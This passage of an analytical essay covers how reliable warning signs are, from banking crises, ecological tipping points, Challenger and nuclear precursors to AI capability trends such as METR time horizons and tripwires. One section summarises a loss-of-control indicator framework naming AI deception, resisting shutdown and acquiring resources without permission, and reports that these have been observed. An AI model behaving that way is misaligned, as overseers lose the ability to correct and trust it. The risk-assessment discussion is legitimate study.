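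More than half of the warnings were false alarms by this three-year test. Sweden, for example, was in the business R-zone in 1998 but had no crisis until 2008. Some other false alarms were just too early. The United States was in the household R-zone from 2002 to 2006, and its crisis began in 2007, so the warnings of 2002 and 2003 count as false and the later ones as correct. Counting country-years also overstates the amount of evidence, because several warnings can come from the same boom, and many countries overheated together in the mid-2000s.

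The measure also missed about 18 of roughly 50 crises, since only 64% came within three years of overheating in either sector. In 2007 Germany was far from the R-zone, but a crisis began there the next year. Greenwood and colleagues could have caught this one by also counting how many other countries were overheating, which put Germany's risk of a crisis within three years at 37%.

Their figures for businesses imply that overheating was present in about 23% of the country-years before a crisis and just under 4% of the others. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 6, much smaller than in the invented earthquake-swarm example. The resulting probability is still much higher because the chance of a crisis in any three-year period was already about 12%.

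Hindsight could have biased Greenwood and colleagues' findings, because they already knew when the crises had happened when they defined overheating, and they set their thresholds using data from the whole period. They got similar results when they recalculated the thresholds with only the data available up to each year. The findings also held when they excluded the 2008 crisis and later years, and when they used other researchers' lists of crises. The idea was not invented to explain 2008, since Claudio Borio and Philip Lowe had published evidence in 2002 that credit and asset prices together predict banking crises.

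Henry Paulson, Timothy Geithner and Ben Bernanke, who helped manage that crisis in the United States, have all taken the view that financial crises are largely unpredictable. They are right if predicting means naming the month or the first bank to fail. But a government facing a 40% risk of a crisis can require banks to hold more capital without knowing either. Greenwood and colleagues calculate that doing nothing makes sense only if the cost of acting on a false alarm is implausibly large relative to the cost of ignoring a real warning.

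### Why systems near a tipping point recover slowly

Some ecologists hope to find a warning sign that works in many different systems. Lakes, coral reefs and grasslands can have a tipping point, beyond which they change suddenly into a different state. A clear lake, for example, can turn murky after enough fertiliser has washed into it. In *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (2009), Marten Scheffer and colleagues argued that very different systems behave in similar ways as they approach a tipping point. The argument has five steps:

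1. A stable system returns to its usual state after a disturbance. If a storm stirs up mud in a healthy lake, the water clears again.
2. As conditions get worse, the forces that restore the usual state weaken. At the tipping point they disappear.
3. The system therefore takes longer to recover from each disturbance. Ecologists call this critical slowing down.
4. Because the system changes more slowly, each measurement is more like the one before it. In statistical terms, autocorrelation rises.
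5. New disturbances arrive before the system has recovered from old ones, so it strays further from its usual state. The variance of the measurements rises.

A simple formula shows how large these effects can be. Suppose that a fraction a of any displacement remains after one day, and that a random disturbance with variance s² then arrives. The autocorrelation from one day to the next is a. The variance V settles at the level where V = a²V + s², because each day's variance is what remains of the old plus what the disturbance adds. This gives:

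V = s² ÷ (1 − a²)

| Displacement left after one day | Days to recover halfway | Autocorrelation | Variance, if s² = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.50 | 1.3 |
| 80% | 3 | 0.80 | 2.8 |
| 95% | 14 | 0.95 | 10.3 |
| 99% | 69 | 0.99 | 50.3 |

Most of the slowdown in recovery comes late. In a standard model of a tipping point, the speed of recovery is proportional to the square root of the remaining distance. Recovery takes only about 40% longer than at the start when the system is halfway to the tipping point, twice as long at three-quarters of the way, and ten times as long at 99%. An ecologist with a short or noisy record may therefore notice nothing until very little time remains. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) reports that variance and similar statistics can be unreliable even when the system behaves exactly as the theory assumes.

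Some collapses give no such warning. A fire or a new disease can suddenly push a system past its tipping point, before its recovery has slowed. Gradual change can also cause a collapse without warning. *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning* (Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos, 2013) showed this with fairly simple ecological models. A system with several parts may recover more slowly from some kinds of disturbance but not others. If the slowing mainly affects the balance between young and old fish, for example, an ecologist who counts only adults might see nothing unusual. Boerlijst and colleagues conclude that researchers need detailed knowledge of how a system collapses to know whether a warning will appear, and that they often get this knowledge only after the collapse.

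Variance can also rise when no collapse is coming. In the formula above, doubling the size of the disturbances quadruples the variance, even if the system recovers just as fast. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identified classes of systems that always show the supposed warning signals but have no tipping point.

*Lack of Critical Slowing Down*, a study of stock market crashes, found that prices became more variable before every known crash but did not show the slow recovery that the theory predicts. Strong rises in variability also occurred seven times without a crash. Rising variability may still be a useful indicator, but it needs a different explanation.

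### Collapses that happen by chance

Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, asked what happens when researchers test warning signals only on systems that collapsed. They simulated a population that had a tipping point but was not moving towards it. With n individuals alive, the rates of births and deaths were:

births = K × n² ÷ (n² + h²)

deaths = e × n + a

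K, h, e and a are constants, and a represents extra deaths from something like hunting. A large population stays near a steady level, where births and deaths balance. Below a certain size, births fall faster than deaths, perhaps because animals can't find mates, and the population dies out. Boettiger and Hastings kept all four constants fixed, so conditions never got worse and any collapse came from an unlucky run of births and deaths.

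They found 266 collapses. The paper gives the total number of runs as 1,000 in one place and 20,000 in another, so the collapse rate is unclear, but the comparison doesn't depend on it. For each collapse, they took 500 measurements that ended while the population was still above the dangerous size. They then calculated variance and autocorrelation in a moving window along each record, and used Kendall's tau to measure whether each was rising. Tau is 1 if a quantity always rises, −1 if it always falls, and near zero if it has no trend.

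Many of the populations that collapsed showed significantly stronger upward trends than populations that survived, even though they all followed the same rules. To die out by chance, a population has to move far from its usual size quickly, before it recovers. Its last few measurements are therefore unusually close to one another and unusually far from the average, which raises both autocorrelation and variance. A researcher with only these 266 records could easily conclude that a worsening environment had caused the collapses and that the signals had warned of them.

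Boettiger and Hastings argue that signals seen before real collapses didn't necessarily work, because most populations that drift away from their usual size soon return to it. In *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013), they add that any unusually large drift raises the variance, whether or not a collapse follows. The signal carries some information, since a population that has already shrunk is closer to dying out. But it reflects a brief stretch of bad luck and gives no reason to expect the environment to keep getting worse.

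Boettiger and Hastings also fitted a model that tests specifically for movement towards a tipping point. It correctly found none in any of the 266 records. They warn that the method could still give false signals, but a researcher who knows what pattern to expect can rule out more of them than one who accepts any rise in variance.

The bitterness and rearmament that historians find before 1914 may have been causes of the war, or they may look like warnings only because war followed, just as the last measurements of a population that collapsed by chance can look like signs of the coming collapse.

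Experiments avoid the problem by including populations that do not collapse. In 2010 John Drake and Blaine Griffen gradually reduced the food supply of some water flea populations, kept it constant for others, and found warning signals before the starving populations died out. Results outside the laboratory have been less encouraging. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) found that early warning signals were of limited use when applied to real lake data. Conservationists could not tell from *No evidence of critical slowing down in two endangered Hawaiian honeycreepers* whether the birds were safe, because they did not know if a crash was coming.

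Honey bee colonies allow a better test because beekeepers have many of them and know which ones died. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) compared colonies that collapsed with colonies that survived, which was necessary to test whether the signal could tell them apart in advance. It found that the signal was of no practical use for this.

### What makes a precursor trustworthy

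Foreshocks and credit booms are better supported than the other warning signs, partly because researchers have observed so many earthquakes and booms. One or two disasters can suggest a precursor but can't show how reliable it is. For a kind of catastrophe that has never occurred, such as one caused by AI, researchers would have to test a proposed precursor on more common events that work in a similar way.

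Even with records of many disasters, testing a precursor requires records of quiet periods that resemble the dangerous ones in other respects. Comparing bee colonies that collapsed in winter with healthy colonies in summer would be a poor test, because a difference in temperature might only reflect the season.

Knowing the mechanism behind a warning sign helps researchers check the sign in other ways. If slow slip causes the GPS signal, tilt instruments near the fault should also detect it. They did not detect it before the Tohoku earthquake, which counts against that explanation. Knowing the mechanism also helps researchers predict when a sign should stop working. Overheating probably leads to crises because optimistic lenders and borrowers let debt grow too large, so past thresholds may be wrong for a country whose banks now hold far more capital. But a convincing mechanism is not enough,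 since critical slowing down rests on sound mathematics and still failed to give useful warnings for bees.

Researchers also need to choose their measure before they look at the results. If someone tries 20 unrelated measures, each with a 5% chance of seeming to work by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will seem to work. Bletery and Nocquet acknowledge that their averaging period of 1 hour 50 minutes was arbitrary. In their first study, the average rose for 23 successive points before the earthquakes, but this run became much shorter when they added recent earthquakes and changed again when they used a different averaging period. Greenwood and colleagues did better by using the same thresholds for every country and checking other cut-offs. Their data end in 2016, so the crises since then would provide a cleaner test than any they could run on the data they had.

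## Near misses and shrinking safety margins

Engineers seldom have dozens of disasters to test a precursor against, but they often have a record of near misses, events that could have become disasters but did not. A near miss follows part of the same path as a disaster, so investigators can find out how far it went and what stopped it.

### Safeguards and luck

A near miss may end harmlessly because a safeguard worked as designed or because people were lucky. When a storm cuts off a hospital's electricity, the backup generator may start, or it may fail on a night when nobody happens to be on a ventilator.

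Suppose the hospital's engineers think the generator has a 10% chance of failing to start, and that this estimate deserves as much weight as evidence from ten past power cuts. Under the earlier rule for revising estimates, a successful start lowers the chance to about 9%, while a failure raises it to about 18%. Even if nobody dies in either case, the engineers should be much more worried after a failure but only slightly less worried after a successful start.

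An unexpected emergency can show that the danger is greater than people thought, even if the safeguard worked. Engineers who expected one power cut in 20 years and had two in a month should raise their estimate of the danger, because the extra power cuts raise the risk far more than a slightly more reliable backup generator lowers it. Many near misses involve both safeguards and luck, as the European crises before 1914 probably did.

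### The Challenger O-rings

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and its seven astronauts died. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two booster rockets. Each joint had two rubber O-rings, a primary ring to hold the gas in and a backup. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded a primary ring, which the design did not allow for. They found similar damage on several later flights, all of which returned safely.

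NASA and Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, held a three-hour teleconference the night before the launch. The forecast was 31°F (about −1°C). Thiokol's engineers feared that cold rubber would be too stiff to seal the joints, and recommended waiting until the temperature reached at least 53°F, as it had been for the coldest earlier launch. NASA officials challenged their evidence, since gas had leaked past primary rings on a flight at 75°F as well as on the one at 53°F. Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers.

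The engineers had compared temperatures only for flights with damaged rings. As Jackson explains in a re-analysis of the data, Thiokol omitted the undamaged flights because it assumed they had nothing to add. The seven damaged flights on their own show no clear pattern, but all 23 earlier flights with usable records do:

| Temperature at launch | Flights with O-ring damage | Flights without |
|---|---|---|
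| 53–63°F | 4 | 0 |
| 66–81°F | 3 | 16 |

If temperature made no difference, there would be only about a 1 in 250 chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the cutoff for the coldest flights was chosen after seeing the data. The University of Waterloo uses the case to teach students what can happen when people judge a trend from part of the data.

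Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989) later used data from the earlier flights to estimate the chance of a disaster. Gas had to erode a primary ring, get past it and then break through the backup ring, so they estimated the chance of each step and combined them. They found at least a 13% chance of catastrophic joint failure at 31°F, compared with about 2% at 60°F. A simple model in course notes from BYU-Idaho gives a much higher figure, over 99.9% at 31°F, but this is the chance of any damage to a ring, which seven earlier flights had survived.

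The temperatures, damage records, weather forecast and statistical methods were all available before the launch, though NASA had little interest in statistics. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) quotes Will Willoughby, NASA's former head of reliability, as saying, "Statistics don't count for anything." The 13% figure came later, and it depends on choosing to model O-rings out of hundreds of critical parts. It also depends on treating temperature as the cause, even though damage had also become more common after technicians raised the pressure used to test the joints, and on extrapolating to a launch 22°F colder than any before. Jackson's estimate of how many of the six primary rings would fail in such cold ranged from one to all six.

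Hindsight is a smaller problem here than in most disasters, because Thiokol's engineers had identified both the O-rings and the cold as dangers before the launch. They could not have shown that the shuttle would probably be lost, and on the 13% estimate it was more likely to survive. But waiting for a warmer day would have done little harm, so even a rough estimate of a 5% or 10% chance of losing the shuttle would have been a good reason for NASA to delay.

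### Normalisation of deviance

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how NASA came to accept damage to the space shuttle's O-rings, a process she called the normalisation of deviance. Engineers find damage they had not predicted, study it and decide that the risk is acceptable. The next flight returns safely, so they come to expect the damage and judge the next, slightly worse case against this new standard. Vaughan concluded that managers had mostly followed NASA's rules and had not knowingly gambled with the astronauts' lives.

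A safety margin is the gap between the strain on a system and the strain that would break it. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, said NASA had misjudged this gap. Gas had eroded one O-ring by a third of its radius, and tests showed that a ring would fail only if the damage went three times as deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the ring was not supposed to erode at all, and that nobody understood the erosion well enough to predict how deep it would go next time.

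Vaughan's account of Challenger is convincing, but accepting small faults is less useful as a general warning sign. Engineers do it with almost every complicated machine, usually without a disaster. Pieces of insulating foam struck shuttles on many flights before one fatally damaged Columbia in 2003. Counting accepted faults would therefore produce many false alarms. It is more informative to ask whether the engineers can explain a fault and say what limits it, which NASA could not do for the O-rings.

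### Why near misses reassure people

In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (2008), Dillon and Tinsley tested whether people treat near misses as successes. In their first study, students and NASA staff judged a manager who had skipped safety checks before launching an unmanned spacecraft. Everyone read about the same decisions, followed by one of three endings: the mission went well, a design flaw caused a problem that the spacecraft survived only because of where the sun happened to be, or the same flaw destroyed the spacecraft. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the near miss as after the trouble-free mission, and significantly lower after the loss.

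A second set of experiments tested what people would do themselves. Participants controlled a Mars rover and had to decide whether to drive on through bad weather or stop. Dillon and Tinsley told everyone the chance of failure, and gave one group an extra paragraph about earlier near misses. That group chose to drive on more often.

The choice might be rational if the escapes had shown that driving was safer than the stated odds. But if the rover has a 40% chance of being destroyed in each storm, it will survive three storms about 22% of the time, so three escapes are only weak evidence against that figure. Dillon and Tinsley also concluded that people felt safer without necessarily thinking failure had become less likely.

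A later paper, *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012), found that the effect of a near miss depends on how people interpret it. People who see it as a disaster that did not happen become complacent, while those who see it as a disaster that almost happened take more precautions. The American Industrial Hygiene Association's *Interpreting Near Misses* calls the research "unequivocal" that people are much more likely to find near misses reassuring than alarming. That is probably too strong, since Tinsley and colleagues could produce either reaction. But it suggests organisations should work out how dangerous a near miss was before deciding how worried to be.

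### How nuclear regulators measure a near miss

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has done this since 1979 through its Accident Sequence Precursor programme. It calculates how likely an incident was to end in damage to the reactor's core. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) sets out the procedure:

1. Power plants report faults and unplanned shutdowns. Reviewers screen out about 85% of the reports as unimportant.
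2. Analysts enter what went wrong into a computer model of that plant.
3. They give the remaining equipment and operators realistic chances of failing, and the model adds up the probabilities of all the combinations of further failures that would damage the core.
4. If nothing set off an emergency but equipment was broken, they calculate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted.

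The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission generally calls an incident a precursor if the estimated probability that it would lead to reactor core damage is at least 1 in a million, an important precursor if it is at least 1 in 10,000, and a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000.

On 10 August 2020 a severe windstorm hit the Duane Arnold nuclear plant in Iowa and damaged all six of its outside power sources. The reactor shut down automatically, and two diesel generators supplied the electricity needed to cool it. Debris clogged a strainer in the cooling water for one generator, but operators bypassed the strainer. Outside power returned after about 25 hours. According to Nuclear Regulatory Commission slides about the event, the emergency systems still worked afterwards and inspectors found no violations.

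The safeguards had worked, yet NRC's *Final ASP Analysis* (2021) put the chance of core damage at 8 in 10,000. This figure includes the chance that the generators could have failed, even though they ran on the day. In the most likely route to core damage, which accounted for about 35% of the total probability, both generators fail, then both of the main emergency cooling pumps fail, and operators cannot restore power within 30 minutes. Without the portable pumps and generators kept at the plant for such emergencies, the probability of core damage would have been about ten times higher.

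Plants can also lose much of their safety margin without any emergency. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that corrosion had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid. Only a thin stainless steel lining still held in the cooling water over an area of about 16.5 square inches. If the lining had burst, debris could also have blocked the emergency cooling system. NRC (2004) estimated that these faults together had created a 6 in 1,000 chance of core damage over the previous year, although different assumptions gave results from about 2 in 1,000 to 3 in 100. The combined estimate was much higher than the estimates for the individual faults because the emergency system might have failed just when a burst lining made it necessary.

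Davis-Besse's staff had seen signs of the corrosion. In 1999 they had to clean the plant's air coolers nine times, after several years when they needed none. The owner told Nuclear Engineering International that the problems "were all recognised, but no collective significance was recognised". *Lessons Learned Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, written for the US Department of Energy, contrasts these signs with the shuttle's damaged O-rings, which pointed much more directly to the eventual accident.

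The accident record provides a rough check on the NRC's probabilities. The probabilities for the 49 significant precursors the agency lists from 1973 to 2002 add up to about one expected case of core damage. None of the 49 damaged a core, but the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, which the list excludes, did. The record therefore fits the calculations fairly well, although one accident would also fit totals several times higher or lower. Two incidents make up about 70% of the total. The larger is a 1975 fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama, which an engineer started while checking for air leaks with a candle. The NRC gave it a 40% chance of core damage. Most plant models still leave out fires inside the plant, so analysts have to assess them separately.

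The same list suggests that American reactors have become safer. It has 33 significant precursors from 1973 to 1979, 12 from the 1980s, three from the 1990s and one since then. Changes in the NRC's methods may explain part of the drop. The trend would be hard to see from core-damage accidents alone, because there has been only one in the whole period.

### Heinrich's ratio

Disasters do not always occur in the same proportion to minor accidents, which makes their risk much harder to estimate. In 1931 H. W. Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company, wrote that for every accident that caused a major injury, 29 caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. Safety managers often draw this ratio as a pyramid and infer that reducing minor accidents will reduce serious ones in proportion.

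Later figures do not support a fixed ratio. In 1969 Frank Bird studied about 1.75 million accident reports and found ten minor injuries for each serious one, although differences in definitions may explain part of the gap with the earlier ratio. The proportions can also change quickly. Data from Lytx, which monitors vehicle fleets, show that the rate of severe crashes fell by 4% in 2025 and that of moderately severe collisions by 41%, while minor collisions rose by 5% and low-severity incidents by 16% (Carrier Management, 2026). The number of low-severity incidents for each moderately severe collision almost doubled in a year. The data come from one company, and better monitoring may have caught more small bumps.

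Minor and major accidents can also have different causes. In 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people. An independent panel later found that BP had mistaken its declining rate of personal injuries, such as those from slips and falls, for evidence that it was controlling the risk of fires and explosions. Even when the causes are the same, a simple count gives every incident equal weight. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists 74 precursors over ten years, of which two accounted for about 65% of the total risk. Inside Climate News' *Google Data Centers Will Bring Nuclear Power Back To Tornado Country* identifies Duane Arnold as one of the two.

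Counting minor incidents is more useful when they are early steps towards a particular disaster. The Three Mile Island accident became serious because a pressure-relief valve stuck open and operators misunderstood what was happening. Such valves had already stuck open nine times at reactors from the same manufacturer, including once at Davis-Besse in 1977. The NRC estimates that the Davis-Besse incident had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to core damage. Thirteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, a senior engineer at the manufacturer warned that operators needed clearer instructions, but the company did not pass the warning on to them.

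## When a trend in AI capability counts as a warning

Nuclear regulators can calculate how close an incident came to a meltdown because they know what else would have had to fail. Nobody has a comparable model of how AI could cause a catastrophe, so forecasters look mainly at capability trends, which are changes in how AI systems perform on tests. The usual reason for treating these trends as warnings, given in Grey and Segerie's *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), is that more capable systems create larger risks. People could misuse them, the systems could pursue goals nobody intended, or societies could come to depend on them in harmful ways.

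### From a test score to a catastrophe

A high score on a test is a reason to fear a catastrophe only if five things are true:

1. The test measures the dangerous ability and not something easier.
2. The ability also works outside the test.
3. Someone, or the AI system itself, would use it to cause harm.
4. Defences would not stop the harm.
5. The harm would be very large.

Even a model's capability can be hard to establish. In September 2026 the AI company OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra, which scored 99.9% on a set of unfamiliar puzzles when it ran inside software that rival developers could not use. With neutral software it scored 62.7%, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. People can reasonably disagree about which score better reflects the model's ability to learn new skills. No test score can show whether anyone wants to do harm, or whether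 the people defending against it would cope.

The figures below are invented. They concern one dangerous ability over one year, and each is the probability that a step holds if all the earlier steps hold.

| Step | Before the test | After a model passes |
|---|---|---|
| The model has the ability | 20% | 80% |
| The ability works outside the test | 50% | 50% |
| Someone, or the system itself, uses it to cause harm | 10% | 10% |
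| Defences fail | 20% | 20% |
| The harm is very large | 10% | 10% |
| All five | 0.02% | 0.08% |

Passing the test raises the estimated chance of a catastrophe fourfold, but only to 1 in 1,250. This estimate is also very uncertain. If the true values in the four middle rows could each be half or double those shown, the chance could be anywhere from 1 in 20,000 to about 1 in 80. The extremes are unlikely because all four values would have to be wrong in the same direction, but a better test of the ability would not narrow the range.

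Even a perfect test could have raised the estimate only fivefold, because the forecaster already gave the ability a 20% chance. If the forecaster had thought it 80% likely, a pass would have raised the estimate by only a quarter. Likewise, a trend that rises as forecasters expected gives them no reason to change their estimates, although the hazard may well be higher this year than last. Their estimates should rise when progress is faster than they expected and fall when it is slower.

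Breaking a danger into steps can also make it look smaller than it is. The table covers only one ability, and 20 similar but independent dangers would together have a 1.6% chance of causing a catastrophe each year. The steps may be linked too, since a model that is good at attacking computer networks may also be good at getting around their defences.

### Criteria for choosing indicators

*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes criteria for tripwires, which are AI abilities that should oblige a developer to have strong protections in place or else delay the model. A tripwire should be connected to a plausible way of causing harm that is difficult to protect against. Without protections, there should be a real chance of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion. The ability should be described precisely enough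 to guide the design of a test, and it should be one that AI could reach fairly soon.

These criteria cover most of the five steps. Karnofsky counts the damage that would remain after society had responded, so an AI model that helped fraudsters might not qualify, because banks would react to the first cases. His six candidates include help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. He calls the list a sketch and does not estimate the damage from any candidate in detail. He discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic, an AI company, and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

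Karnofsky wants each tripwire to come with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run in practice. Most existing tests are much easier, which makes them better at ruling danger out than at detecting it. Suppose that 99% of models with a dangerous ability would pass an easy quiz, as would 60% of models without it. A pass multiplies the odds that a model has the ability by only about 1.7, while a fail divides them by 40. Once models pass all the easy tests, developers can no longer use those tests for reassurance. Karnofsky thinks that if a model passes the limit eval, its developer should assume there is a strong possibility that it has the ability, although the model might still fail in the real world.

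*Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposes a way to find earlier signs. Experts list what AI still cannot do, then draw a map with arrows from each missing ability to the others it would make possible. An ability with many outgoing arrows, or one that lies on the only route to something important, is a "canary", or early warning sign. To try this, Cremer and Whittlestone interviewed 25 experts about the obstacles to AI that performs as well as an average adult on economically useful tasks. One of their three candidate canaries was flexible memory, which they thought would let a system keep learning and revise what it had learned.

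Cremer and Whittlestone drew that map themselves and call it far from definitive. Their method also assumes some time will pass between the canary and whatever it makes possible. If one training run produces both, there is no warning. They would rather have some false alarms than miss an important change. That is sensible when an alarm leads to closer monitoring, but not when it leads to an expensive delay.

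The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* borrows a method from intelligence agencies, which list the signs of an attack beforehand and then watch for them. It defines a potential indicator as a behaviour that would in theory point to loss of control, and an indication as documented evidence that the behaviour is happening. The seven potential indicators include deception, resisting shutdown and acquiring resources without permission. The paper sets out six warning levels. At level 1, researchers have seen the behaviour only in experiments. Level 3 requires a consistent pattern of incidents in real use, and at level 5 people can no longer correct the system.

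The distinction stops people from counting an imagined behaviour as evidence. But the Institute for Security and Technology reports that all seven behaviours have already appeared in experiments or real use, and that there is no hard evidence yet of AI's potential for loss of control. If all seven can appear in systems that people still control easily, seeing one of them is weak evidence of a coming catastrophe. The levels would be more useful if each incident also had an estimate of how much worse it could have been, as nuclear incidents do.

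Karnofsky's criteria are the best guide to which abilities deserve expensive precautions, because they include the size of the harm. The institute's list also covers how a system behaves when nobody has asked it to do harm, which a capability test leaves out. Neither these two proposals nor the canaries require an estimate of how often the sign would appear if no catastrophe were coming, and for AI we have to estimate that false positive rate by argument.

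### Time horizons

The best-known capability trend comes from METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems. It measures how difficult a task is by how long a person takes to do it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It has more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
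2. An AI model attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time a person needs.
4. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's 50% time horizon.

A curve of this kind can be written as:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and b sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1 and the 50% horizon is four hours, the model has an 80% chance of completing a one-hour task. It has a 99% chance only on tasks that take a person less than two and a half minutes. METR does not report 99% horizons, because measuring them accurately would require many more short tasks.

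The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI system can complete, though people often take it to be the length of time the system can work alone. The system usually finishes these tasks several times faster than a person would. A model with a two-hour horizon may also succeed reliably on some two-hour tasks and fail reliably on others, rather than succeeding half the time on each. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

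Horizons have grown very quickly. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives 80% horizons of a few seconds for the best models of early 2020 and four hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. By then METR was running out of hard tasks, and in May 2026 it warned that 50% horizons above 16 hours were unreliable. If only five tasks were longer than 16 hours, one extra success would raise a model's success rate on them from 40% to 60%, enough to move its horizon from below 16 hours to above it.

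Adding longer tasks is the obvious remedy. When METR (2026) enlarged the task set in January, it recalculated the horizons of 14 models, and the new values mostly fell within the old margins of error. It enlarged the set again in November. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would reach about ten working weeks in a year.

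The same update included tasks that call for judgement, and models did much worse on them. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Developers can train a model by trial and error on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as coding and mathematics. Training this way is harder when nobody can quickly tell whether an answer is good.

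A longer time horizon is relevant to danger because most ways of causing a catastrophe would take a long series of steps. A model that can finish a week of programming could plausibly carry out more of a cyberattack than one that fails after ten minutes. But METR's original tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, and no one is trying to stop the model. The trend is therefore strong evidence of progress in software work and much weaker evidence that a model could carry out a week-long attack while people tried to stop it.

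### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines scores from many tests into one number. It is less vulnerable to the problem METR had than a single test is, because new tests can replace those that models have mastered. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that leading tests often become too easy within two years of release, and that test questions have leaked into many models' training data.

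According to a rule of thumb Naam describes, each gain of about five points on the index went with a doubling of the 80% horizon among the models METR has tested. Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's own version of the index to estimate that the best models could complete tasks that take 30 to 40 hours. His estimate was close to the working week METR later reported, so the index had modest success in predicting other test results.

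The index is less specific evidence of danger than a time horizon. A model could gain five points by improving at mathematics or at finding flaws in software, and only the second would directly help an attacker. The index is most useful for noticing a change in the overall pace of progress.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Automating AI research could affect all the other trends. Karnofsky proposes a tripwire for AI that can do all the work of a leading company's research teams at a similar cost, or that dramatically speeds up progress compared with 2022 to 2024. A company with a few hundred top researchers might then have the equivalent of hundreds of thousands. Sarma and colleagues call the degree of acceleration the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains in capability, in a RAND report that language models drafted and human researchers checked.

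METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of this acceleration so far. METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's internal index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI but stressed that this figure was very uncertain.

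Anthropic set a threshold at which it would need stronger security and internal monitoring. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes the threshold as AI that speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In August, Anthropic said it had not reached the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks it probably has, according to a comment Zvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The threshold has been hard to apply because people have to separate AI's contribution from everything else that changed.

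The figure of two warrants caution. Progress may have been unusually slow in the period METR used for comparison, and the index covers tasks that are easy to check. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, cited by Naam, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement, and Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that METR depends on Anthropic's cooperation for access. The report is still substantial evidence, because it rests on data nobody else outside the company has seen and its conclusion surprised some of METR's own staff.

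Faster AI progress does not necessarily lead to further acceleration. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates the claim that AI will soon automate AI research from the claim that progress will then keep accelerating until AI far exceeds human ability. The second claim depends on a loop in which better AI adds labour to the total research effort, and that effort produces better AI. If each gain led to another 80% as large, the gains would shrink and total five times the first. If each gain led to another 20% larger, the tenth gain after the first would be about six times as large as the first.

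A doubling of speed could be an early stage of either pattern. Davidson became much more confident that automation is near, but only moderately more confident in a runaway loop. He argues that the experience at Anthropic rules out the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments would strongly limit the benefit of extra research labour from the start. Such a shortage might still limit it strongly later.

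Faster research is also a warning because it leaves less time to prepare. If research doubled in speed, a defence that takes two years to build would face what used to be four years of progress by the time it was ready. AI might speed up work on the defence too, but changing laws and replacing old equipment in hospitals and power stations depend much less on research.

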